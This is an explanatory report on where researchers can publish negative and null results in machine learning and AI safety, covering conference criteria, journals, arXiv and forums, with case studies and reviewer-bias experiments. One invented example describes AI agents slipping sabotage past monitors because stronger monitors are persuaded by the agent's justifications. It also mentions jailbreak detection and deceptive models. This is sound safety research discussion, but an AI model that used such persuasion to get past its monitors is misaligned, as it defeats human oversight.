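Zhang and his co-authors also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For a standard set of 50,000 small images, with 3,072 numbers per image, such a network needs about 103,000 parameters. Networks in common use at the time had more than a million. They speculated that the training procedure acts as a hidden form of regularisation. NeurIPS treats this speculation as secondary and the negative result as the paper's main argument, which illustrates why authors need not supply a remedy.

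Neither paper reports a null result. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved an impossibility theorem. Zhang and his co-authors found a clear experimental effect that contradicted an accepted explanation, so their paper is close to a negative result about an existing method. Neither can be dismissed by suggesting a better learning rate. NeurIPS gives no example of authors building something that did not work. Zhang's paper won a best paper award at ICLR in 2017, so papers this strong did not need a special category.

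### Two invented submissions

Two made-up papers about AI safety show how the criteria would work for less famous results.

In the first, a team has a new oversight method, a way for a weaker supervisor to check a stronger model's work. A second model lists the flaws in each answer before the supervisor decides whether it is correct. The team hoped to raise the supervisor's accuracy by 5 percentage points. On 4,000 questions, the supervisor is right 71.0% of the time alone and 71.4% with the list. If the supervisor is right in only one of the two conditions on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points and the confidence interval runs from about -1.0 to 1.8. The interval excludes a 5-point gain, so the result is precise.

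It currently fails on quality because it only shows that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. The team could improve it by writing perfect lists of flaws by hand and giving them to the supervisor. If accuracy still did not rise, the team would have shown that the problem lies in how the supervisor uses criticism.

The paper would probably still fall short on significance and originality. Nobody uses the method, and nobody outside the team expected it to work, so its failure doesn't contradict a common belief. Running it on more questions or models would not change that.

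The hand-written lists might. Many researchers hope that criticism will help weak supervisors, and evidence that a supervisor can't use even correct criticism would be relevant to all their methods. But that would be a different paper, with the team's own method as only one example. It would need several supervisors and kinds of task, and probably more work than the original project.

In the second paper, a team examines a safety method that many developers already use, in which one model reads the log of an AI agent's actions and flags sabotage. The team plants sabotage in 3,000 logs and tests six monitors. Detection falls from 85% with the weakest monitor to 60% with the strongest, although developers assume that more capable monitors catch more. The team suspects that stronger monitors follow the agent's written justifications better and so are more easily persuaded by them. When the team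 deletes the justifications, the decline disappears.

This paper does well on every criterion. It explains the failure and tests the explanation, affects a method people rely on, and contradicts a common assumption. The team does not have to design a better monitor. But if an earlier paper had already reported the decline, reviewers could treat this paper like the linear classifier.

The two papers could be equally honest and precise. Their chances of acceptance differ mostly because of what other people believed beforehand, which the oversight team could not control. Karl and colleagues similarly proposed in 2024 that negative results for novel methods should be surprising. Requiring surprise is a defensible way to ration reviewers' time, since failed methods vastly outnumber overturned beliefs. But most unpublished null results are failed methods, and the Negative Results type will leave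 nearly all of them unpublished.

### Choosing another type or track

The monitoring team might do better submitting to NeurIPS under the General type. Reviewers of General papers are told that new insight from evaluating existing methods is as valuable as a new method, and their instructions do not describe the bar for significance or originality as high. General is probably the safer choice for a solid, useful but only mildly surprising negative result about an existing method. It offers less to the oversight team, because reviewers also consider whether a submission handles a difficult task better than previous work did, and the team's method does not.

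Authors can also submit under Use-Inspired when a method fails in a real application. Reviewers there expect an analysis of why the authors' choices were effective or ineffective. They also expect the work to address a need of people outside the NeurIPS community, which rules out many alignment experiments.

NeurIPS also has an Evaluations & Datasets Track with its own review form. The announcement's example for that track is *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (Gu and co-authors, 2025), which reports negative results from experiments on medical AI. The organisers acknowledge that the paper is both use-inspired and negative, but place it there because it focuses on evaluation. Much safety research also consists of evaluations. The monitoring team's paper should go to that track if its main contribution were the set of 3,000 logs, but the main track would fit better if that contribution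 were the explanation of why stronger monitors do worse.

### How many negative results NeurIPS accepts

NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission or acceptance numbers for each contribution type since making its decisions in September 2026. Without them, nobody outside the organising team can tell whether the new type has made acceptance easier or harder.

In 2025, the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 (24.5%). If 1% of that many submissions were Negative Results papers and reviewers accepted them at the same rate, NeurIPS would publish about 53 a year, roughly as many as ICBINB and Insights accept together.

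However, new categories can be much more selective. In the first year of its Position Paper Track, NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers it considered, about 8%. The organisers attributed the low rate to the nature of position papers and to their strategy for the pilot, so it may not apply to other new categories. At 8%, the same 1% would yield about 17 accepted papers.

### The acceptance test at TMLR

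*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a free online journal that takes submissions all year. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers assess whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether the paper clearly communicates findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. The editors base their decisions on these two criteria.

TMLR's editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". They ask reviewers not to reject a paper because it doesn't set a new benchmark record or its method isn't novel enough, and, when in doubt, to assume that someone would be interested. NeurIPS requires authors to show that a negative result contradicts a popular belief, whereas TMLR only requires them to make clear that some researchers in their area could learn something from it.

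The first question also suits null results, because authors can answer a complaint about weak evidence by either running more experiments or claiming less. Suppose a reviewer objects that the oversight team tried only one supervisor and barely tuned its method. At most venues this objection is hard to overcome, since the team can never try every setting. At TMLR the team can replace "listing flaws does not help supervisors" with "for this supervisor, on these questions and with these settings, listing flaws raised accuracy by less than 2 points". The evidence supports the narrower claim, which is still useful to a reader considering the same idea.

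Claims can become too narrow to interest anyone. The editors' example is a report from a machine learning class that re-runs a published paper's experiments. Reviewers could reject it if it offers no insight that generalises, even though the students learned from it. A reproducibility report could pass if it systematically studies where a published method holds up and offers lessons that others can act on. The oversight team would therefore be wise to include the experiment with hand-written lists even at TMLR, but it does not have to show that the outcome is surprising.

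The editors add that a paper generated by an AI system with little or no human involvement is currently unlikely to pass. That would probably exclude automated null results like the one Sakana AI submitted to ICBINB.

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* states that papers should be accepted if they meet the two criteria, even if the contribution is modest. It lists reproducibility studies as in scope, but not papers that merely re-implement an idea someone has already reproduced. A paper whose main purpose is reproduction can earn a special certification if it adds substantial value, for instance through further baselines or ablations. The certification gives a little extra recognition to negative results about existing methods, but there is no equivalent for a new method that failed.

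At Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), an editor assigns at least three reviewers, who do not know who the authors are. The paper becomes public at that point, and the reviews become public once all of them are in. According to *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an audit of the journal's public records, the typical wait from the third review to the decision is about six and a half weeks.

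TMLR keeps rejected papers online with their reviews. This is unusually helpful for null results, because someone planning the same experiment can find the failed attempt and read what three specialists thought was wrong with it. Some authors may fear a public rejection, but they can remain anonymous. If they choose to add their names, they can't submit a revised version to TMLR.

Authors also need to plan the order in which they publish. TMLR accepts work from preprints and non-archival workshops, but not work that has already appeared at an archival venue, even if it has since been expanded. A team could follow a non-archival ICBINB paper with a full paper at TMLR, but it could not reuse text, figures or results from a paper in the Insights proceedings.

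### A conference slot for journal papers

Publishing in a journal does not normally include a talk or poster at a major conference, where many machine learning researchers meet collaborators and employers. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML now share a track that lets authors present journal papers. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 papers for its 2026 Journal Track, of which 64 come from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. The presentations will take place in December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, alongside the main track.

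A null result published in TMLR can in principle reach NeurIPS without passing a test for surprise, but it must pass a second selection. The paper becomes eligible either through a certification, which depends on whether its editor and reviewers think the work is appropriate for the conference track, or through one of the journal's higher awards. The certification is selective, and the published rules do not prevent reviewers from considering the significance and novelty that they had to set aside when deciding on acceptance.

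The 64 titles give some indication of the outcome. Most name a new method or a theoretical result. A few concern limitations, such as *Exploring the Limitations of Layer Synchronization in Spiking Neural Networks*, and at least one paper, *Beyond Semantics*, seems to question a common assumption about the intermediate text that models produce while reasoning. No title mentions a failure of the authors' own method. This is weak evidence, since authors rarely put a failure in the title, but an author with a modest null result should plan on the journal publication and not rely on also getting a conference slot.

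Reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, has a simpler arrangement. On 29 October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began taking submissions year-round. Its editors say they will continue to focus on technical correctness. If a paper is accepted by a set date, they expect its authors to present it at the next Reinforcement Learning Conference. Papers do not go through a second selection, but the audience is much smaller.

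### The Alignment Journal

A new journal covers AI alignment specifically. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, argued in the Alignment Journal's plan of April 2026 that each existing outlet serves alignment research badly in its own way:

- Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature.
- Machine learning conferences place too much weight on short-term capabilities, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated.
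- Workshops filter poorly for quality, cost a lot to attend and do not give researchers formal publications for their careers.
- Preprints and forums are very fast, but only the most popular work gets close scrutiny from experts.

ICBINB and Insights both publish archival papers, so the complaint about workshops is too sweeping for negative results. The complaint about forums matters more here, because a failed project is unlikely to be among the most popular posts, so experts are unlikely to check whether the team made a mistake.

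The editors' main remedy is to pay reviewers. In April they expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible scale, a competent review would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and an excellent one would earn double. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The editors thought about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, given that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They called the payments an experiment that they might change or abandon.

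Under the same plan, reviewers are anonymous during review, and the journal names them by default once it accepts the paper. One reviewer writes a summary for readers, which the editors first called a reviewer abstract and now call a review summary. It describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and who would benefit from reading it. The authors can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers can't agree.

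For the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, the editors tried paying reviewers $100 to summarize a paper. One reviewer described a paper's main result as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Another, Daniel Herrmann, warned that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, then explained what the paper contributed instead. Such summaries could help null results a good deal. Readers of a failed experiment mostly want to know whether the idea failed or the team implemented it badly, and a paid specialist who has read the paper closely can tell them how far to trust the result.

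When the Alignment Journal set out its scope in September 2026, its editors said that it includes negative results and that they would like more of them. They gave four examples: impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise something that failed for a reason the authors can explain. The last example covers a team's own failed project, which neither of NeurIPS's model papers describes.

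The policy is much narrower than it first sounds, because the journal focuses on theory. A paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Experiments are welcome as tests of such a claim, and so are rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems. But the editors reject without review several common kinds of paper:

- Evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance.
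- Interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.
- Training techniques that lack a principled basis and that authors judge mainly by performance.
- Attacks and defences that do not engage with theory.

The oversight paper would probably fail at this stage, and so would the paper on the lie detector that did no better than a simple existing method. The monitoring paper might pass if it turned its explanation into a general claim about when a monitor can be persuaded.

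The editors require a paper to be correct, to advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. If a paper doesn't meet this standard but could be useful to someone at some time, they direct it to preprint servers and to venues that judge only correctness. Most null results are useful in this way, because they matter a great deal to the few people who are about to try the same thing, whenever that is.

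Authors must post a preprint under their own names before they submit. The journal is archival, but its editors will consider a paper that has appeared at a workshop or conference if the authors have extended it substantially. This suits a team that has published a four-page paper in the Insights proceedings and can no longer submit the work to TMLR. Papers that pass the first screening appear on the journal's website during review, so readers can tell when one has been rejected or withdrawn. The editors accept that this may put some authors off.

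*The Alignment Journal* first invited selected authors, then announced on 22 October that it was open for submissions (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). According to its homepage, the journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and has four papers under review and none published. One of these papers reviews the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI, and another studies the conditions under which training would let through a system with catastrophic goals. Neither is an account of the authors' own failed project. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a philanthropic fund, is paying for the first year, with additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

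## Preprints, blog posts and forums

A researcher who does not want to wait for reviewers, or expects a rejection, can post a null result online instead. The usual places are arXiv, forums such as LessWrong, the research blogs of AI laboratories, and personal websites. None has formal peer review, but they differ in how hard they are to get into and how easily readers can find and cite a null result there.

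### arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where machine learning researchers routinely post preprints. Volunteer moderators, who are specialists in the subject, look at each submission before it appears. They judge whether it is a serious piece of research that would interest others in the field, but they do not review it as a journal would.

The rules have tightened over the past year because AI tools have made papers much quicker to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024. Four recent rules could affect someone with a null result:

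- Endorsement. Since 21 January 2026, anyone posting in a field for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field, as Jones (2026) reports. A university email address used to be enough. Endorsers should check that the author knows the basics and that the paper suits the subject area, but they don't have to check the results.
- Monthly limit. Since 1 October, each person has been able to submit two papers a month. According to The Insider (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap.
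- Reviews and position papers. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section takes these only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. Ordinary research papers are not affected, as The Decoder notes. A team can therefore post its failed experiment straight away, but not an essay arguing that the field should give up on the whole approach.
- Unchecked AI text. Authors who leave obvious machine errors in a paper face a one-year ban. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* explains.

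The endorsement rule probably matters most, because many small safety projects come from people who are new to the field and may not know an established author. Few teams will reach the monthly limit.

In its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv says it typically declines course projects, undergraduate research, proposals for future research and "very short work", but it gives no page count. A four-page workshop paper is probably long enough, but a two-page one may not be. Moderators can also decline a paper for lack of novelty or significance, and they look more closely at later submissions from anyone they have turned down.

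Researchers can post a negative result about an existing method to arXiv as a comment on a paper already in the archive, and a comment need not be a complete paper. If the lie-detection team found that the classifier from the earlier paper had learned to recognise topics rather than lies, it could post a few pages as a comment on that paper, and the original authors could post a reply. Each person may comment only once on a given paper and has to make any further points by revising the comment. A team whose own new method failed has no earlier paper to comment on, so it has to write a full one.

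Under the timetable in arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday normally goes online at 20:00 that day, and one that arrives on Friday morning goes online on Sunday evening. Moderation can take much longer. ITHome's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) relays a warning from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, that a few authors submit so many poor papers that good ones wait days or weeks.

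A paper posted on arXiv gets a permanent identifier and a DOI, the reference number that publishers use, so other researchers can cite it like any other paper. arXiv won't delete it merely because the authors change their minds. Moderators don't give feedback, so authors hear only from readers who write to them.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public forum where a good deal of AI safety research appears as blog posts. Anyone can open an account. Moderators screen each new user's first submission and, if they reject it, send the author their reasons. *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes these reasons. After that, moderators mostly act only when they think something has gone wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum, which also carries safety research, has a similar check on first posts.

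The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers, run by the same organisation as LessWrong. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong.

A forum post has no required length or format, and established users can publish whenever they like. Researchers cite forum posts by their web address, which is less reliable than a DOI because an author can edit a post after someone has cited it.

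The main advantage of forums over arXiv is feedback. Readers can comment on a post and vote on it, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Posts with more karma stay visible for longer, so early votes partly determine how many people see a post.

### Laboratory blogs and personal sites

Only a laboratory's own staff can post on its research blog, after whatever checks their managers require. Some teams use regular updates to publish results that do not warrant a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team set the example with monthly updates, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed in 2024, posting on the Alignment Forum. Google DeepMind's team described its first update as a mix of early steps on larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results that did not yet meet its bar for a paper.

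A post that collects a team's small findings suits null results well. Nobody has to argue that a failed experiment deserves its own paper, and the team already has readers who follow its work. But researchers outside the team can't publish there, and they can't tell how carefully colleagues checked any particular result.

Anyone can post on a personal website immediately and without review. But readers may never find the page, and it may disappear when its owner stops paying for the site. *Research Notes Oct 2024* (Case, 2024), which describes a set of unfinished alignment projects, includes citation instructions and a link to a dated copy at the Internet Archive, so the notes should remain available if the site closes. Anyone with a failed project on a personal site could do the same in a few minutes. This doesn't bring in readers, though, and many authors use their own site mainly to direct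 people to a forum.

### DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders

The best-known recent null result on these forums is *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. An SAE is a second network that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped each feature would match an idea a person could name, such as danger or profanity. The team, like much of the field, had put a lot of work into SAEs.

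The team reasoned that if SAEs found the right features, they should help with some task that people already cared about. It chose the detection of harmful requests, including requests that users had disguised with a jailbreak (text that tries to get a model past its refusals). The researchers took activations from Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, and compared two kinds of detector:

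- A linear probe multiplies every number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labelled examples. This is a cheap, standard method, and it was the baseline.
- An SAE probe does the same with only one or a few of the SAE's features.

The researchers expected the linear probe to do at least as well as the SAE probe on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

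They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Four of the six jailbreaks appeared in training, and the other two appeared only in the final test. The final test also included new kinds of harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

The team measured each detector by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. With about twenty features, the SAE probe matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones,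 the opposite of what the team had predicted.

A further experiment helped to explain the gap. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded some information that helped the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues also checked whether they had treated SAEs unfairly. Their original SAEs were trained on general text, so they trained new ones on chat data and adjusted the old ones, but this closed only about half of the gap. They also disclosed that their comparison slightly understates how useful SAEs were. They had used an SAE feature to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this difference before training the detectors, so the linear probe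 also benefited from the SAE's help in cleaning the data.

The team then shifted its priorities from basic research on SAEs to other topics, including the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. It speculated that the whole field had invested too much in SAEs. The team called its own experiment disheartening but not sufficient to support this view, and also cited similar failures that other groups had reported on other tasks. The few successes tended to involve narrow or artificial problems.

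The DeepMind authors said they had not turned this material into a paper because it was a collection of small findings and not a good fit for one. The negative result itself could have passed peer review. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar failures of SAE probes at the main ICML conference, and two of the DeepMind authors also worked on that paper. Karl and colleagues' impression that negative results about existing methods have a better standing fits this case, since SAEs were popular and many people wanted to know whether they worked.

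### The replies to the DeepMind post

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether any detector does better when it relies on a few readable concepts, rather than what the team said it tested. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that cope better with unfamiliar prompts. He thought the result was valuable but showed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs.

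Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that his team had changed direction because of several failures and known faults in SAEs. He said he would have been happy if SAEs had come close to the linear probe, but the large gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts. He also said that members of his team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. Marks later conceded that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably did need to change their minds.

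Another reader suggested that a fairer test might be whether SAE features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. An SAE might find the model's own representation of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the definition people used to label the prompts.

A good peer reviewer makes these kinds of objections, and anyone can read them next to the result. A conference's reviewers might have asked for the fairer test before accepting the paper, but on the forum the authors could answer without running it.

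### Boris the Brave's failed projects

In June 2025, a researcher who goes by Boris the Brave published *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) on LessWrong. He was on a sabbatical and teaching himself AI safety. Some of his projects had produced useful results, which he had written up separately. This post covers three that had not, each in a few paragraphs with links to a short write-up and the code:

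1. Multiplication. Earlier research had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and use it to add. Since log(a × b) = log a + log b, Boris wondered whether models multiply by adding logarithms in the same way. He found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number. But he could not show that removing it had a significant effect, and he found no equivalent of the helix. He concluded that models probably multiply differently, and gave reasons, such as the difficulty of computing logarithms in this type of network.
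2. Memorisation. He trained small networks to memorise random true-or-false facts, to see how models store information. The solutions depended on coincidences among the facts, so there was no general mechanism to read off. The networks stored about two facts per parameter, which he later learned was a standard result.
3. A cheaper SAE. A colleague gave him an early look at a new kind of SAE that is much easier to train. Boris reduced its reconstruction error by 10%, but he was not convinced that its features were good enough to justify more time.

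The post contains far less evidence than DeepMind's. Boris mostly describes what he saw, with few measurements and no error bars. Readers who want to know how thoroughly he looked for the helix have to read the write-up or run the code.

One reader replied to Boris at length, praising him for writing about failures and commenting on the individual projects. The reader thought that projects with code and a write-up hardly counted as failures, and wanted to hear about those abandoned at an earlier stage, including any obvious blunders. When Boris said he hadn't expected anyone to read the projects in such depth, the reader admitted to having taken only a quick look and to having only just noticed that the code for the third project was in a private repository.

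Boris published a sequel, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025), and replaced "failed" in the title with "minor" because people had complained about it. By then he was working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and could not yet write about his project there because Redwood sets a high bar for publication. He had also turned an earlier blog post into a paper submission.

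### What the two posts can and cannot show

The DeepMind post took much more work than Boris's three small projects, which he did largely alone while learning the field. The post's eight authors trained and adjusted many SAEs, tested them on thousands of prompts and drew on several parallel studies. The DeepMind team was also better known and had released a widely used set of SAEs, so its loss of confidence in them was news whatever the details of the experiment. Few people had a similar reason to follow Boris's work on multiplication.

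The SAE post accordingly received more attention than Boris's post, which got one detailed reply. In June 2026, LessWrong's list of the team's posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, showed the SAE post with 117 points and 15 comments. Only one of the team's other ten posts had scored higher, though some of those were only days old. On the Alignment Forum, which counts votes separately, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* shows 58 points and six comments. LessWrong's moderators also included the SAE post in their recommended posts, and the site's podcast carried a narrated version.

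However, putting effort into a post doesn't guarantee that it will get attention. In his sequel, Boris noted with some annoyance that his most popular LessWrong post was one where he gave an AI model a light-hearted online personality quiz.

The two posts differ in effort, reputation, topic and number of authors, so nobody can say whether Boris would have had more replies with better evidence or a better-known name. Both posts also got at least one useful response. Posts that nobody answered are harder to notice, and there may be many of them. Votes and comments don't measure whether a null result served its main purpose of stopping others from repeating the experiment. To learn more, someone would have to collect a large sample of failure reports, including ignored ones, and ask readers what they did differently after reading them.

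### What forum readers want from a null result

Neither forum has a set format for failed experiments, but readers and moderators have said what they value. Their comments suggest five things:

- The point at the start. LessWrong's moderators advise new authors to say in about three sentences who the post is for, what its main claim is and, if possible, what the strongest evidence is.
- Stated confidence. The moderator who recommended the SAE post praised its authors for reporting negative results, for explaining how their views had changed, and for judging well how much the results should change them.
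- A plain account of what happened. Boris's reader wanted the mistakes and bad decisions too, because newcomers tend to repeat the same ones.
- Code that people can open. The same reader asked for links from each experiment to its own code.
- A connection to safety. A reader of Boris's sequel liked the projects but could not see which risk they addressed.

Strong baselines matter as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the ICML paper, the researchers admitted that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly fooled them at first, but the gains disappeared each time they tried hard to find a better simple method.

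The lie-detection team could meet most of these expectations in one paragraph: "We built a lie detector that reads a model's activations. It beat a simple baseline by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1. We had hoped for a gain of 5 points. We are 95% confident that this version is not worth using, but only 60% confident that the idea is wrong, because we suspect that the detector learned to detect topics rather than lies and we haven't tested that. The code and every setting we tried are linked below."

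The two confidence figures are the most useful part, because without them a reader would know that the detector failed but would have to guess whether the authors blame the idea or their own attempt at it.

### A bad idea or a bad attempt

A short failure report often leaves that question open. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being good, where a good idea works whenever someone builds it correctly and a bad one never works. If a team tries the idea and it fails, how far a reader should lower that 30% depends on how likely the team was to have built it correctly.

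How much a failure should lower readers' confidence in an idea depends on how much they trust the attempt. If there was an 80% chance that the team made a serious mistake, the chance that the idea is good falls only from 30% to about 26%, because the failure is nearly as likely with a good idea as with a bad one. If the chance of a mistake was 40%, it falls to about 15%, and if it was 5%, to about 2%.

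In his sequel, Boris describes trying to control how strongly a model attends to an instruction by adjusting its activations, using the difference between upper-case and lower-case text. This looked promising until he moved to a more advanced model, where any adjustment made the instruction less prominent. A different technique gave similar results. He still thinks the idea is plausible, but readers have little basis for judging whether he is right.

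Authors can reduce this uncertainty with little effort by showing that their setup gives the right answer in a case where they already know it. Boris did this by accident when his memorisation experiment reproduced a standard result. He thought the result was too small to write up, but it gives a sceptical reader evidence that the code worked. But even after thorough checks, Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs were poor, whether harmful intent is not a simple concept inside the model, or whether even an ideal SAE should have been expected to do better.

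Expert readers can help narrow the possibilities, but they choose what to read, and the editors of the Alignment Journal make the same complaint about forums in general. The SAE post drew specialists who questioned the logic of the experiment, but only one reader tried to help Boris, and one of his three code links did not work for that reader.

Even correct and useful results can go unnoticed. In the replies to the SAE post, one researcher pointed to a 2023 comparison of simple methods for finding concepts inside a model. Linear probes classified very well but relied mostly on accidental patterns. An even simpler method worked well for both classifying text and steering the model. These results appeared only on LessWrong and as a single figure in a longer paper. In hindsight, the researcher thought the results should have had their own paper.

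## How reviewers judge null results, and review before the results are known

Comparing the review scores of papers with positive and null results would not show whether a null result itself lowers the score, because the null papers may also be smaller or less careful. A fair test would randomly assign each reviewer one of two versions of the same study that differ only in the result. Researchers have run such experiments in economics, medicine and psychology, but apparently not in machine learning.

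### One study, two results

The most detailed experiment is *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022). The researchers invited 14,087 economists at 200 leading institutions to take a ten-minute online survey, and 480 completed it. About a quarter of the respondents were PhD students, 7% were journal editors and 13% were associate editors.

Each participant read short descriptions of four studies, loosely based on real papers. In one, researchers gave $8,000 towards college to each of a randomly chosen half of 1,188 high school graduates, and later checked how many had completed a degree. Some participants read that the money had raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, from 17%. Others read that it had raised the rate by 1.1 points. The sample size and the standard error (2.9 points) were the same in both versions, so only the larger gain was statistically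 significant.

Participants then estimated the chance that a named journal would eventually publish the study. Their estimates were 14.1 percentage points lower for the null versions (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2). This is a relative drop of 24.9%, which implies that the average estimate fell from about 57% to about 42%. Some participants also rated the studies' quality, and their ratings were 37.3% of a standard deviation lower for the null versions, roughly the distance from the middle of a ranking to the 35th percentile. Others rated importance, and their ratings were 32.5% of a standard deviation lower. Both groups expected other researchers to mark the null versions down even more than they did.

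Editors and PhD students penalized null results by similar amounts, as did researchers with many citations and those with few. So an author can't count on an experienced reviewer to judge a null result less harshly than a beginner would.

The survey measured opinions about imaginary submissions, and only 3.4% of the invited economists took part. The opinions still matter, because authors act on them. In the study by Franco and colleagues, most of the researchers who explained why they had dropped a null result thought it had no chance of publication. The economists, however, thought the null versions were about three quarters as likely to be published as the positive ones. If they are roughly right, some authors are giving up on null results that a journal might well have accepted, at least when the study is as large and well designed as those in the survey.

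### Whether the penalty is a mistake

Reviewers could defensibly mark down a null result if they expected an effect, because they may suspect an error, just as readers of a failed machine learning experiment suspect a bug. Chopra and colleagues tested this explanation by showing some participants a forecast from 24 experts. The penalty should have shrunk when the experts had predicted almost no effect, since a null result then gave no reason for suspicion, but it did not change detectably. When the experts had predicted a large effect, the null version lost a further 6.3 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 11.4).

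NeurIPS now wants its reviewers to reward negative results that contradict a common belief, but the economists expected journals to treat surprising null results worst. The evidence that surprise makes the penalty worse is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the difference between the effects of the two forecasts was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Still, if reviewers first react to a surprising failure by doubting the experiment, telling them to value surprise may not help authors much.

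In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career economists rated how precisely each study had measured its effect. They rated the null versions 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although both versions had the same standard error. This was an error of reasoning, because precision depends on the standard error and not on the size of the effect.

Even a fair reviewer might rate the two versions differently. In the college example, the null version's confidence interval runs from about -4.6 to 6.8 points. That includes the 6.6-point gain from the other version, so a reader could not conclude that the money is useless. The positive version's interval, about 0.9 to 12.3, is just as wide but excludes zero, so a reader can conclude from it that the money has some effect. The penalty might be smaller for a null result precise enough to rule out any useful gain, but the experiment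 did not include one.

The way authors report the numbers can affect the penalty for a null result. Half of the design compared standard errors with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this large if there were no true effect. With p-values, the penalty on quality was larger by 34.4% of a standard deviation. The penalty on the chance of publication was also 3.7 points larger, but that difference could be noise. A team with a null result is probably better off reporting the measured gain with its standard error than writing "not significant (p = 0.7)".

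### Reviewers at real journals and a real conference

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises a similar test by Emerson and co-authors. They sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version. They also found more errors in the null version and gave higher marks for methods to the positive one, although the methods were identical. A low mark for methods therefore doesn't prove that a null paper has poor methods, since the reviewer may have looked harder for faults after seeing the result.

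The effect was smaller in psychology. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, tested for it at a conference they had organised in 2015. They added a dummy abstract to the real submissions, with a significant result for some reviewers and a nonsignificant one for others. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the 127 reviewers rated the significant version about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.039). The organisers called this a small bias and thought it unlikely to have changed acceptance rates much at that conference.

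The experiment may have exaggerated the bias, because abstracts could have at most 300 words and reviewers had little to judge except the result. But it may also have understated the bias, because the reviewers came from a community that may have been unusually careful to give null results a fair hearing. The organisers were known for their commitment to open science, and their keynote speaker was Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who often writes about publication bias. Neuroskeptic notes that the few earlier experiments of this type, including the orthopaedic one, generally found larger effects.

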